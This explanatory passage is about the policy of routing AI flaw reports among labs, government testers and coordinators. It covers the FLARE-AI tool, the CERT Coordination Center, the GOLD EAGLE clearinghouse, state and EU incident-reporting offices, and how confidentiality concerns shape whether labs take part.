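In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a centre, independent of both the labs and the government, that would route reports of AI flaws to all the developers concerned. Longpre is also a lead author of FLARE-AI, a tool that handles part of this routing. A person who finds a flaw fills in one form and selects recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, and the tool sends the report to each one selected. The team built it after reviewing 12 existing reporting systems and finding little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

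An institute could use FLARE-AI, but its staff should enter the models they want fixed, not lab A's model. The tool selects recipients according to the model named in the report, so entering lab A's model would reveal its name to developers, coordinators and public incident databases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and depends on labs choosing to engage with it.

FLARE-AI can also send reports to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs between software companies since 1988. The center might hide lab A better than a direct message would, because it handles reports from many sources and lab B couldn't assume that a warning came from a government test. The center belongs to a federally funded research institute. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the institute must avoid conflicts of interest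 and generally can't compete with private companies. Labs therefore have less reason to fear that the center will exploit their secrets.

The center already receives selected reports from GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the White House (2026) launched in July. That route would work for a flaw in open-source software that two labs use, but not for a jailbreak. By late July the government hadn't explained what confidentiality protections would apply to the reports it receives.

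The offices that receive incident reports are the least suited to passing on a warning. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as generally one-way, with a company reporting to an authority after an event that meets a legal definition. A weakness that testers found before anyone suffered harm often won't meet that definition. Under California's law, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the federal government, so a report could reach CAISI. But the law doesn't list other labs as recipients, and the public summaries will combine reports and keep them anonymous. New York is setting up an office within its financial regulator, and the EU's AI Office receives reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models.

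Linking onward warnings to these offices could discourage labs from taking part. The Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to a duty to report, and it said in slides for a NIST workshop in May that it has no role in mandatory reporting. An institute that wants candid replies to its warnings would have a similar reason to keep those replies separate from any regulator's files, though it couldn't promise to withhold information that the law required it to disclose.
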